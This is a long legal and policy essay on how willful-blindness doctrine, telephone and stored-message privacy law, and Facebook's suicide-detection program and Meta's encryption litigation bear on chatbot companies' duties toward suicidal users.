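Every large chatbot company knows that some of its users are suicidal. The main question in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) was whether general knowledge of this kind is enough to make a company liable. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided the case in eBay's favor. eBay knew that sellers were using its site to sell counterfeit Tiffany silver, because Tiffany had sent it demand letters, the results of test purchases and thousands of notices about particular listings. Under trademark law, a company is liable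 if it keeps supplying its service to someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

Tiffany argued that eBay had to act once it knew of a substantial counterfeiting problem. The court instead required knowledge of which particular listings were infringing. eBay had removed the listings that Tiffany reported and suspended repeat offenders. The court added that if eBay had suspected particular sales and shielded itself from learning about them, that might well have counted as knowledge. But eBay had spent millions of dollars looking for counterfeits. According to Stanford CIS's (2008) summary of the earlier trial ruling, the judge rejected a broader definition of willful blindness because general knowledge would then have been enough.

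The same distinction applies to suicidal users. If OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% holds for a small service with 10,000 weekly users, about 15 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If users are independent of each other, the chance that none of them would is about 3 in 10 million. The company can therefore be practically certain that it has such users, even though the chance that any particular user is one of them is only 0.15%.

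Even a flag may not establish a "high probability". A user flagged by the illustrative classifier used earlier has only a 12% chance of showing the signs. If a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors also flagged the user, the chance would rise to 92%. In practice, errors are rarely independent, so repeated flags from the same classifier provide much weaker evidence than this.

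It is also unclear whether a classifier's score can count as a company's belief. *Global-Tech* requires a subjective belief, and the evidence in that case concerned what Pentalpha's president knew and did. If no employee saw the scores, a plaintiff would have to argue that the software's output was in effect the company's belief, or that managers knew what the scores probably showed and chose not to look. Negligence may therefore fit the hundreds of flags alleged in the Raine case better than willful blindness.

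Staff who believe that a particular user is in danger can review that user's conversation without disturbing anyone else. But if they know only that about 15 users in 10,000 are in danger, they have to check all 10,000 to find them. If this general knowledge were enough for willful blindness, every large service would be willfully blind unless it monitored everyone, and a rule about dishonest ignorance would become a duty to monitor.

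However, *Tiffany* is an imperfect fit for private conversations. Tiffany could look at eBay's public listings and report the fakes, but nobody outside a private chat can report that someone in it is suicidal. A company that waits for specific information may therefore never get it. This is a good argument for a law that requires automated detection, such as California's, but not for treating a company as if it knew about a person it has never identified.

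### When knowledge isn't enough

Willful blindness helps a plaintiff only as much as knowledge would, and under some laws that isn't very much.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs argued that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack in Istanbul by letting the terrorist group use their platforms and doing little to stop it. The statute covers people who aid terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, the Court unanimously required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrongdoing. It was reluctant to impose liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. Proof that the companies had avoided learning about ISIS accounts would have helped to show knowledge, but not participation.

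The Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Sony and other record labels sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices in two years about customers sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. Over that period, it cut off 32 customers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

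The Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Under Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion, a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about the infringement isn't enough, even when the provider has received repeated notices about particular accounts. Willful blindness is a substitute for actual knowledge, so it can't establish liability either.

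*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) criticizes the majority in *Cox* for treating a service like a product. A company that sells video recorders has no further contact with its customers, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and can end it when it learns what that customer is doing. The criticism is stronger for chatbots, because the company supplies every reply. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result for the narrower reason that a notice identified an internet connection, but Cox couldn't tell which member of the household, or which neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, had used it. A chatbot company usually knows which account wrote a message, although people share accounts too.

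Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects litigants to use *Cox* in disputes about AI systems that do things their makers didn't intend. *Cox* should help a company most against claims that it aided someone else's crime, as some plaintiffs allege over Tumbler Ridge. It is less useful in a suicide case where the family blames the chatbot's own words, because the company is then doing more than providing a connection. *Cox* could also weaken *Tiffany*. Ochoa notes that *Tiffany*'s trademark rule is nearly identical to the copyright rule the Court has now rejected, and he predicts that defendants will challenge it.

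### Reporting without searching

Congress distinguished knowing about abuse from looking for it most clearly in its law on child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online provider to report apparent abuse material to a national clearinghouse as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge" of it. In 2024, Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. Enticement can consist entirely of text, so the duty now covers some conversations as well as images. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report and $1 million for later ones.

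But subsection (f), titled "Protection of Privacy", says the section doesn't require providers to monitor their users or the content of their communications, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. Any provider with 100 million users can be almost certain that some of them have illegal material. If declining to scan counted as willful blindness, subsection (f) would be nearly meaningless.

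A provider would be in a weaker position if a moderator received a credible complaint about an account and managers ordered the moderator not to look at the account. Whether "actual knowledge" in this law includes willful blindness is debatable. The word "actual" seems to exclude constructive knowledge, but the Supreme Court has said that a willfully blind person "can almost be said" to have actual knowledge.

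Section 2258A doesn't cover suicidal users, and the rules that do apply to chatbots differ in whether they require knowledge. California's SB 243 requires a crisis referral when a user *expresses* suicidal thoughts, so a company can't excuse a missed referral by proving that it didn't know. *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have recognized, so there is no need to prove willful blindness there either. But SB 243's special protections for minors do depend on what the company knows. If a user mentions starting eighth grade, and employees who see this disable the age check on her account so that they can keep treating her as an adult, willful blindness could give her the protections that the company was trying to avoid.

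### Four ways of not knowing

A company can know little about its users for very different reasons. The four designs below illustrate this, assuming that the relevant law requires knowledge that a particular user is in danger.

A messaging company introduces end-to-end encryption after criminals steal its users' messages, knowing that it will no longer be able to detect suicidal users. This almost certainly isn't willful blindness, because the company has no belief about any particular user and has an obvious reason for the change unrelated to avoiding knowledge. Its case would be weaker if staff were already investigating a specific user and encrypted that person's conversations to end the investigation.

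**Logs cut after a lawsuit.** A chatbot company that used to keep conversations for a year now deletes them after a day. Here it matters which lawsuit came first. If a newspaper had just obtained millions of its users' chats in a copyright case, shorter retention would be a sensible way to protect them. If a bereaved family had just used old safety flags to show that the company ignored warnings, the same change would look more suspicious. Even then, a company that reads or scores conversations before deleting them has not avoided learning what they contain. It has mainly reduced the evidence of what it learned, and the ability to notice a pattern over several weeks. (It must still preserve anything relevant to litigation that it reasonably expects. A court can punish a party for destroying evidence without using the doctrine of willful blindness at all.)

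**Switching off a classifier because its flags created liability** is the closest of the four cases to Pentalpha's conduct. The company had a working way to find out and deliberately gave it up so that it could say it didn't know. This may meet both parts of the *Global-Tech* test for users whom staff already believed to be suicidal. But the doctrine would probably not cover someone who joins the next day, because the company has no particular belief about that person, even though its motive was equally bad. A lawsuit on the new user's behalf would need a different basis, such as negligence or a law that requires detection.

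If a company publishes a model that people run on their own computers, and no conversation reaches its servers, it has no belief about a particular user and no source of information to avoid. This is the easiest case for the company, but designing a product this way from the start isn't a complete defense under every law. After the music-sharing service Napster lost in court, Grokster and StreamCast distributed software without a central index that they controlled. Ochoa recounts that the Supreme Court in 2005 found evidence that they wanted users to infringe copyright in their failure to develop filters, their pursuit of Napster's former users, and an advertising business that grew with use. The missing filters wouldn't have been enough on their own.

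### Evidence of motive

Courts disagree about how much a good reason for staying ignorant should matter. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors need not separately prove that a defendant avoided the truth to have a defense if caught. Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, suggested that blame may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. He doubted that a defense lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying is as blameworthy as one who knowingly presents false testimony.

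Motive is still useful evidence of whether someone deliberately tried to avoid a fact. In *Global-Tech*, the Court couldn't think of any reason for Pentalpha's president to mislead his own lawyer except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability". A company that encrypts messages can offer a much better explanation for its choice.

The most useful documents would be those written before the decision. A security review that lists hackers and dishonest employees as threats would support the company, while a message recommending that the company stop collecting self-harm scores because families might use them in court would support the plaintiff. Neither would necessarily settle the question, because people in a large company have different reasons for supporting the same change. Plaintiffs have raised similar questions in lawsuits over Meta's encryption and Apple's storage.

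The company's other actions are harder to explain away than a single message. If it cited privacy when it deleted suicide-risk scores but kept the full conversations for advertising, privacy probably wasn't its main reason for deleting the scores. If it switched off a classifier because most alerts were wrong, it should have measurements of the errors and some record of looking for a better method. It could also have kept using the classifier to show crisis lines, without saving the scores or sending alerts to staff. A company that considered and rejected this option would struggle to argue that it was protecting its users.

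### The negligence alternative

Willful blindness is arguably a distraction in suicide cases. Negligence law requires a company to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks, whether or not it knows that a particular user is in danger, and OpenAI's own estimate makes it hard to call suicidal users unforeseeable. A car company has to install working brakes even though it doesn't know who will crash. On this view, the person who joins after the company switches off its classifier has a straightforward claim, because the company knew about the risk, had a way to reduce it and stopped using it.

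This argument is strong, but foreseeability doesn't settle whether a company owes a duty or what the duty requires. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed other considerations, including the moral blame attached to the defendant's conduct, the burden of imposing a duty and the consequences for the community. One of those consequences is loss of privacy, which affects many people who are never in danger. California's constitution explicitly protects privacy, and in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994) the same court held that this right applies against private organizations as well as the government. Courts have also limited duties for the sake of confidentiality, as in *Bellah*, where a psychiatrist didn't have to warn a suicidal patient's parents.

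The weight given to privacy should depend on what the plaintiff thinks the company should have done. Privacy is a weak objection to an automatic crisis referral, but a much stronger one to having staff read everyone's conversations or to abandoning encryption that protects millions of people from theft and surveillance. The company that switched off its classifier is therefore the most exposed of the four to a negligence claim, and its earlier use of the classifier helps prove that detection was practical. A competitor that never built a classifier could be just as careless, but a family suing it would probably need an expert to show that it could have built one.

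## Telephone and stored-message law: who may listen and who may tell

Telephone companies carry calls from suicidal people every day. American law doesn't hold them responsible for danger in a call they didn't hear, and it forbids them to listen to calls at random to check for danger. A different law covers messages that a company stores, and it mainly limits whom the company may tell about them. Congress wrote both laws long before many people confided in machines.

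### Telephone calls

Under the Communications Act of 1934, a telephone company is a common carrier. It must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, and it can't refuse customers because it dislikes what they are likely to say. Courts have accordingly been reluctant to hold it liable for its customers' speech. In *Anderson v. New York Telephone Co.* (1974), a preacher used rented telephone equipment to play callers recorded accusations against a bishop. The bishop complained, but the company left the line connected. New York's highest court held that the company wasn't liable, even though it knew about the recordings, because it had only supplied the equipment.

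The Wiretap Act of 1968 limits what the company may listen to. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), makes intentional interception a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Telephone staff may intercept calls when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's rights or property. But a company that carries voice calls for the public may not use "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks. An engineer may therefore sample calls to check the sound quality, but not to look for callers in despair. Using a classifier instead probably wouldn't avoid this restriction, since the U.S. Code defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device.

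A company that overhears something by accident has only limited freedom to report it. The Wiretap Act lets it tell the police about contents it obtained inadvertently if they appear to concern a crime. Suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, so this exception fits a murder plot much better than a suicide threat. If a caller tells the operator directly, the operator can call for help because they are a party to the conversation.

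Carriers have duties toward people in crisis, but these begin when the caller asks for help and don't require the carrier to listen to the call. Carriers must connect calls to 911 and to the 988 crisis line. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring wireless carriers to route 988 calls by the caller's rough location instead of the phone's area code, so that someone who has moved reaches a local center. The center doesn't learn the caller's exact location.

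A chatbot company can't easily claim the telephone company's protection from blame, which makes sense partly because the telephone company must carry the call and may not listen. Neither is true of OpenAI. A chatbot company chooses its customers and can ban them, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and it also writes half of the conversation.

The ban on random monitoring wouldn't stop OpenAI from looking for danger either. It applies to "wire" communications, which have to contain a human voice, so typed messages fall outside it. A lawyer might try to apply it to people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. That would probably fail, because the Wiretap Act generally lets a party to a conversation intercept it, and the company's machine is the other party. (State law can be stricter. California requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential call.)

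### Stored messages

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers messages that a provider holds, such as email. It doesn't stop the provider from examining messages on its own servers, so a company can run a classifier and have staff review the messages it flags. But the company may not knowingly divulge the contents to anyone else unless an exception applies. "Contents" includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so an alert that only mentions self-harm, without quoting the message, probably counts too.

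Under an emergency exception in the current text, which FindLaw reproduces, a provider may disclose message contents to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. The person in danger can be the user, so the exception covers suicide as well as violence. This law therefore didn't require OpenAI's August 2025 policy of not referring suicidal users to the police.

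Congress has loosened the exception over time. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), an earlier version required a provider to "reasonably" believe there was an "immediate" danger. Congress removed both words in 2002. A provider that makes an honest mistake now has a good defense, but it still has to believe that disclosure can't wait. This could be a problem for OpenAI's newer referral rule, which doesn't require a user to have discussed a target, means or timing, because a reviewer may sensibly think the police should know about such a user without thinking they need to know today.

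The exception also allows disclosure but doesn't require it. A company that stays silent doesn't break the Stored Communications Act, though a court might still find it negligent. The next table shows whom a company could tell if the Act covered its service, the situation was an emergency and the user hadn't consented.

| Recipient | May the company disclose what the user wrote? |
|---|---|
| Police in the United States | Yes |
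| A county government's crisis team | Yes |
| A crisis line run by a private charity | No |
| Police in Canada | Not directly, on a literal reading |
| A parent, partner or friend of an adult user | No |
| The person whom the user has threatened | No |

Some of these results are strange. A company could send armed officers to a suicidal user's home but couldn't ask the user's sister to visit. It also couldn't pass the conversation to most of the local centers that answer 988 calls, because they are private nonprofits, although its chatbot could urge the user to call. Canadian police are excluded because the Act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local agency. OpenAI could still go through the FBI, as it did in the case of the Brazilian farmer, but the direct contacts with Canadian police that it promised after Tumbler Ridge would be harder to use in an emergency.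 The separate exception for inadvertently obtained evidence of a crime allows disclosure to "a law enforcement agency", but a company could hardly rely on it for evidence that it built a classifier to find.

The Act would also complicate any attempt to apply *Tarasoff* to chatbots. A state court could require a company to warn the police in an emergency, because federal law allows that disclosure. But if the court required the company to warn the intended victim, or a suicidal adult's parents, the company would have to break federal law to comply.

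Consent solves most of these problems, and Trusted Contact relies on it. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the administrators of a dead man's estate could consent on his behalf to the release of his email, though the Act didn't oblige Yahoo to release it. Parents might therefore be able to read an adult child's messages after a suicide, even if the company couldn't have warned them beforehand.

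### Is a chatbot company a provider or the other party?

All of this matters to OpenAI only if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The Act applies to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbots may well be both, because they transmit prompts and replies and store them as a history. It states that there was no known reported decision squarely on the point in the spring of 2026.

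Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, makes a strong case in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that the Act covers chats with hosted AI models. She points out that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for over 20 years, even though only a computer answers. Courts have also treated search queries as contents. She cites the surveillance-law experts Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the Act's history that a communication doesn't need a second person. The government seems to agree. Homeland Security investigators relied on the Act in a 2025 warrant application for a ChatGPT user's data, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

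She argues more convincingly that a prompt is a communication than that OpenAI is a provider. Many businesses receive messages without offering a service that carries them. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon wasn't an electronic communication service just because customers could write to it, and a New York court reached a similar conclusion about the airline JetBlue in 2005. On this view, someone who confides in ChatGPT is writing *to* OpenAI, as a customer writes to a shop. Judge Stein took a related view when he let The New York Times have the 20 million chats. The National Law Review reports that he contrasted people whose calls had been wiretapped with ChatGPT users, who "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. But he was weighing privacy in a copyright case, not interpreting the Stored Communications Act.

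If OpenAI is the recipient, the Act might protect users very little even if it applies. One exception allows disclosure with the consent of either the sender or an intended recipient, so OpenAI could arguably consent to its own disclosures.

"Remote computing service" is a better fit, because a chatbot company's product is the processing of text that people send it, whereas Amazon and JetBlue used computers to sell other things. But the Act protects contents held by such a service only if the service holds them "solely" to provide storage or processing and meets a further condition on what else it may use them for. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a man accused of murdering his brother wanted the brother's messages from Snapchat and Facebook for his defense. The California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover the companies at all, because they could access and use customers'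 information for their own business purposes.

This reasoning would be bad for chatbot users, because OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, which looks like a business purpose of its own. Opting out might not be enough, because safety scanning could count too. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, object that users would lose the Act's protection even if their provider merely scanned email for malware or child abuse images. They argue that making a service safer is part of providing it, and that no other court had ruled this way. They have the better argument, because otherwise a company that checked messages for signs of suicide would become free to sell them, while a company that never looked would have to keep them confidential. The digital rights group EFF has asked the California Supreme Court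 to overrule the decision.

Most specialists still expect the Act to apply. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a 2026 panel whose lawyers thought the Act probably covered many chatbots, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated. Pell and Salgado have proposed that Congress define "processing services" to suit modern systems, which would remove much of the doubt.

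OpenAI invoked the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed, but Judge Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applied, The Canadian Press reports. She ruled only on what OpenAI had proved in one dispute over court secrecy, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the Act applies to every chatbot.

In another case, OpenAI emphasized consent instead. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a user couldn't sue because she had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties. These positions are legally compatible, since consent is one of the Act's exceptions. But if accepting the terms were enough, OpenAI could share almost anything with almost anyone, and it would have no legal need for Trusted Contact's careful invitations. Courts don't always accept such broad consent. In 2013,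 a federal judge in California let Gmail users sue over automated scanning for advertising because Google's terms hadn't explained the scanning clearly enough.

If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI could alert a sister, a crisis line or a threatened neighbor without breaking it. Users would then depend mainly on state law and the company's promises.

### What OpenAI's request figures count

OpenAI behaves much like a covered provider, whether or not the courts decide that it is one. Its policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires American police to have a warrant or its equivalent to get the text of a chat. In an emergency, they can ask without one, but they must describe the danger, explain why there is no time for legal process and show how the data would help. OpenAI then decides case by case. It normally tells users before it discloses their data, but may stay silent if telling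 them could be dangerous.

OpenAI has published the number of requests and disclosures for the second half of 2025, and the number of requests for the first half of 2026.

| Type of request | Requests, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Requests, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |
| Content, such as chats | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 224 | 146 | 620 |

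Emergency requests and requests for non-content data both nearly tripled. Emergencies were about 3% of the total in both periods, so the increase probably reflects police learning to ask OpenAI for data more than users becoming more dangerous. Pfefferkorn predicted this kind of growth in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. She noted that OpenAI had received only 71 government requests in the second half of 2024, and argued that any company that stores readable data about its users will attract requests for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794, about 11 times as many.

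In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests. It may have been protecting users carefully, or it may have turned down officers who were trying to save a life. Some of the requests may have named an account that didn't exist. The figures don't include the reasons for not disclosing data or separate suicide from violence.

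They also count only formal requests from law enforcement agencies. If OpenAI's reviewers find a threat and call the police themselves, that call isn't an emergency request, so the more than 200 referrals OpenAI made in the third quarter of 2026 are counted separately. The counts also leave out alerts to parents and trusted contacts, as well as national security requests, which OpenAI may report only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, that range was 0 to 249, so there could have been none or far more than the 10 emergency requests.

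## Facebook's suicide detection and the encryption of Messenger

In 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Facebook began using machine learning to look for suicidal users, and it called emergency services about some of them. Its parent company, now named Meta, later encrypted Messenger so that it could no longer read people's messages to each other. New Mexico and Nevada have since asked courts to treat that encryption as a danger to children.

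### How the detector worked

Facebook had long let people report a friend's worrying post, but many posts about suicide went unreported, or friends reported them too late, according to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018). The company first tried to find such posts with a list of keywords. This worked badly because people also use those words loosely, as when someone says they have so much homework they want to kill themselves.

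Facebook then trained a classifier on posts that friends and family had reported and its reviewers' decisions about them. The first version split a text into chunks and gave each chunk a weight, which was high if the chunk was much more common in suicidal posts than in other posts and negative if it was much rarer. One classifier scored the post and another scored the comments under it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, combined these scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week.

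The comments on a post were a strong sign of how urgent it was. People in imminent danger tended to get replies like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts got "I'm here for you." Facebook later added neural networks, including one that scored each comment separately. The system used the highest score as well as the average, so one alarmed friend could affect the result even if everyone else seemed relaxed.

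*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) describes the choice of negative examples as the team's breakthrough. The engineers first trained the classifier to distinguish suicidal posts from all other posts, and it raised too many false alarms. They got better results when the negative examples were a smaller set of posts that friends had reported and reviewers had dismissed, including many that used suicidal language casually to complain about things like homework. Human review therefore supplied training data as well as decisions, and a company that can't read its users' messages loses both.

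Software also ranked the reports so that reviewers could reach the most urgent ones sooner, as Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) explains. If a reviewer thought someone was at risk, Facebook showed that person helpline numbers and suggested contacting a friend. If the danger seemed imminent, the company might call local authorities.

### About 3,500 people, and no outcomes

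By September 2018, Card writes, Facebook had worked with first responders on over 1,000 wellness checks prompted by its automated detection. Two months later, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Zuckerberg's figure may include people whose friends had reported them, so it doesn't show how many the automated detection found. The 3,500 people amount to nearly ten a day, about four times the rate at which OpenAI referred users to the police in the third quarter of 2026.

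The figure also doesn't show how many of these people were in danger. If 90% were about to attempt suicide, the program was a remarkable success, but if only 10% were, about 3,150 people had an emergency visit they didn't need. New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* describes four police reports that The New York Times examined, which are far too few to estimate a success rate. In one case, the police arrived in time to intervene in a livestreamed suicide attempt. In two, they arrived too late. In the fourth, a woman told them that she wasn't suicidal, but they made her go to a hospital for an evaluation.

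Facebook said it didn't track the outcomes of its emergency calls because of privacy. This is a weak reason, since the company had already helped the police find the person. It could have asked the police to choose one of three answers (in danger, not in danger, not found) and published only the totals.

In the 2019 medical journal article *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous argued that the technology behind Facebook's suicide detection program had moved faster than the clinical evidence. They praised the program's aim but thought it should meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Torous called it "black box medicine", Advisory Board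 (2019) reports. Facebook replied that it was looking for content and not measuring anyone's mental health.

In *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the legal scholar Mason Marks objected to the data Facebook used to train its suicide classifier. Facebook didn't know which users had gone on to attempt suicide, so it could only train the classifier to find posts like those that had worried friends and reviewers. That may be enough to justify showing someone a helpline number, but not sending the police.

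Marks also opposed Barnett and Torous's suggestion that Facebook track each user's risk over time. He argued that this would give every user a permanent mental health profile and still miss people who attempt suicide impulsively. Facebook said it deleted scores within 30 days if they were too low to merit review. OpenAI's notes about earlier warning signs don't resolve his objection, because the company tested whether the notes improved ChatGPT's replies, not whether they predicted suicide attempts.

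### Why Facebook left out the European Union

Facebook excluded the European Union when it expanded the program beyond the United States. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Facebook and the intertwining of mental health machine learning and social media* attributes this to data privacy laws. The main obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which bans processing "data concerning health" unless an exception applies. New Atlas writes that the program is a privacy violation under the GDPR, but when Facebook announced the exclusion in 2017, the regulation had not taken effect and no regulator had ruled on the program under it.

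Facebook's argument that it scored content rather than people probably would not have helped much. The company has to connect a high score to an account before it can help anyone, and the score then suggests something about that person's mental health. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data from which someone could infer sensitive facts.

One exception allows a company to process health data to protect someone's "vital interests", but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. This fits an unconscious patient much better than someone who is typing and could be asked for consent. A lawyer might argue that an acute crisis can make a person incapable of consent, but this couldn't justify scanning everyone else's posts to find out who is in crisis.

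The other exceptions are more promising but limited. Users can give explicit consent, though many of those at risk might not. Processing is also allowed if users have "manifestly" made the information public, which would exclude posts shared only with friends. A legislature can also permit processing by law for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Such a law would at least settle publicly whom a company may scan and what it may do with the result.

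In 2020, Instagram began using a partial form of detection in the EU. Classifiers automatically hid or removed posts about self-harm, but Instagram didn't pass the posts to reviewers who could call emergency services. This protected other users more than it helped the people who wrote the posts.

### What encryption took from Messenger

Messenger had offered end-to-end encryption as an option since 2016, and in December 2023 Meta began making it the default. The company could no longer scan the contents of messages encrypted this way or give them to police who had a warrant.

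Encrypting Messenger didn't switch off the suicide detector. Facebook has described the detector as covering posts, comments and live video, and Meta's *Suicide prevention* lists posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram. The main loss was in detecting child sexual abuse. According to testimony in Nevada's Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), Meta made 27 million reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in 2022, 85% of all the reports of abuse material the clearinghouse received.

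Encryption's harm to suicide detection is harder to see. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, testified that people were increasingly using private messages to share their most intimate information. If disclosures of suicidal thoughts are also moving to private messages, a detector that covers posts will find fewer of them every year, even if it works perfectly. Encryption makes it hard for Meta to extend the detector to those messages.

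Several safeguards still work when messages are encrypted. Anyone in a conversation can report a message, and Meta can then read the content included in the report. Meta can also use information outside the messages, such as an account's age or an adult's repeated attempts to contact teenagers. Software on the phone can check content without sending it to Meta, as Instagram does when it blurs images that seem to contain nudity.

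Reporting is more useful for some dangers than for others. Anthony Gonzales, a Nevada investigator, testified that children exploited by adults are often too embarrassed to report it, and that their parents may refuse to cooperate. A friend who receives a message about suicide has much less reason to hide it. Facebook described friends' reports and comments as its strongest signal that someone was at risk. But a private chat may include only one friend who could notice the danger.

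### Instagram goes the other way

In 2026, Meta removed end-to-end encryption from Instagram's messages. It said that few people used the feature, according to Fine Day Radio's *New Mexico wins 375m verdict against Meta could force platform changes*, and confirmed that WhatsApp would stay encrypted. Child safety advocates welcomed the change, though Meta didn't give child safety as its reason.

Low use by itself doesn't explain very convincingly why Meta removed encryption from Instagram. Encryption there was optional, and few people change their settings, so low use was partly a result of Meta's choice of default. Messenger's encryption became widespread because Meta turned it on for everyone. Meta announced the Instagram change around the time of its trial in New Mexico, which suggests another possible motive but doesn't prove it. Whatever the reason, users who had chosen encryption on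 Instagram lost it because Meta changed its mind.

### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, $375 million in total. The verdict concerned how Meta had described the risks of its platforms to young people, not encryption specifically. Meta said it remained "confident in our record of protecting teens online", according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

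The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court to ban end-to-end encryption as part of the remedy for a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, he found that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He treated encryption differently on each service.

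| Service | Ruling on encryption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Must stay off for five years | Meta had already removed it |
| Facebook | May continue | Few teenagers in New Mexico use Facebook, and encryption may benefit people elsewhere |
| WhatsApp | May continue | WhatsApp doesn't recommend strangers, and the benefits of privacy outweigh the risk |

The judge concluded that most of the danger came from Meta's algorithms, which recommended children's accounts to adults and adults' accounts to children. Meta's internal research in 2019 had found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. The judge therefore barred Meta from recommending minors' accounts to adults they aren't connected to, and from letting those adults message them. These rules don't require Meta to read messages, but it has to estimate users' ages.

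His reasoning about Facebook gives encryption little protection in other states. It rests partly on how few local teenagers use the service, so a court elsewhere could reach a different result. His reasoning about WhatsApp is more general, and he adopted it after a psychiatrist testified that WhatsApp helps predators target children.

The judgment also describes problems with automated reports. A commander in the state's unit for internet crimes against children testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". About 75% of them also required a warrant, because nobody at Meta had looked at the material before sending it. The judge ordered Meta to have a person review reports of new abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending them, and to improve its detection rate for such material by at least 5% over the five years. That target could be difficult to meet with an encrypted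 Messenger, depending on how Meta measures the rate.

Meta plans to appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### Nevada

In February 2024, Nevada asked a court to stop Meta from making encryption the default on Messenger for Nevadans under 18. The state argued that Meta had misled people about the safety of encryption, taken unfair advantage of users who didn't understand the risks, and broken a state law against willfully using encryption to conceal a crime.

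The evidence that encryption had done harm was suggestive but weak. A southern Nevada task force received 6,773 tips in the year before the March 2024 hearing, about 721 of them related to Meta. Gonzales said that such reports had become less frequent since December 2023, and the court noted that nobody had suggested another cause. But the decline covered less than four months, when Meta had only begun to roll out encryption. It also doesn't show whether there was less abuse or Meta was detecting less of it.

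Meta answered that encryption protects teenagers' intimate messages and that its competitors use it too. Apple has encrypted iMessage since 2011, and an estimated 80 to 85% of young Americans have iPhones. Gonzales agreed that predators could use another encrypted service. His best reply was that Messenger is connected to Facebook and Instagram, where an adult can find a child and start a private conversation. An adult on iMessage first needs the child's phone number or email address.

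EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked the court to leave default encryption in place. Nevada's request would also affect adults, which is one reason to be wary of it. If Meta could read a teenager's messages, it could also read what the teenager's mother, doctor or older brother wrote in the same chat.

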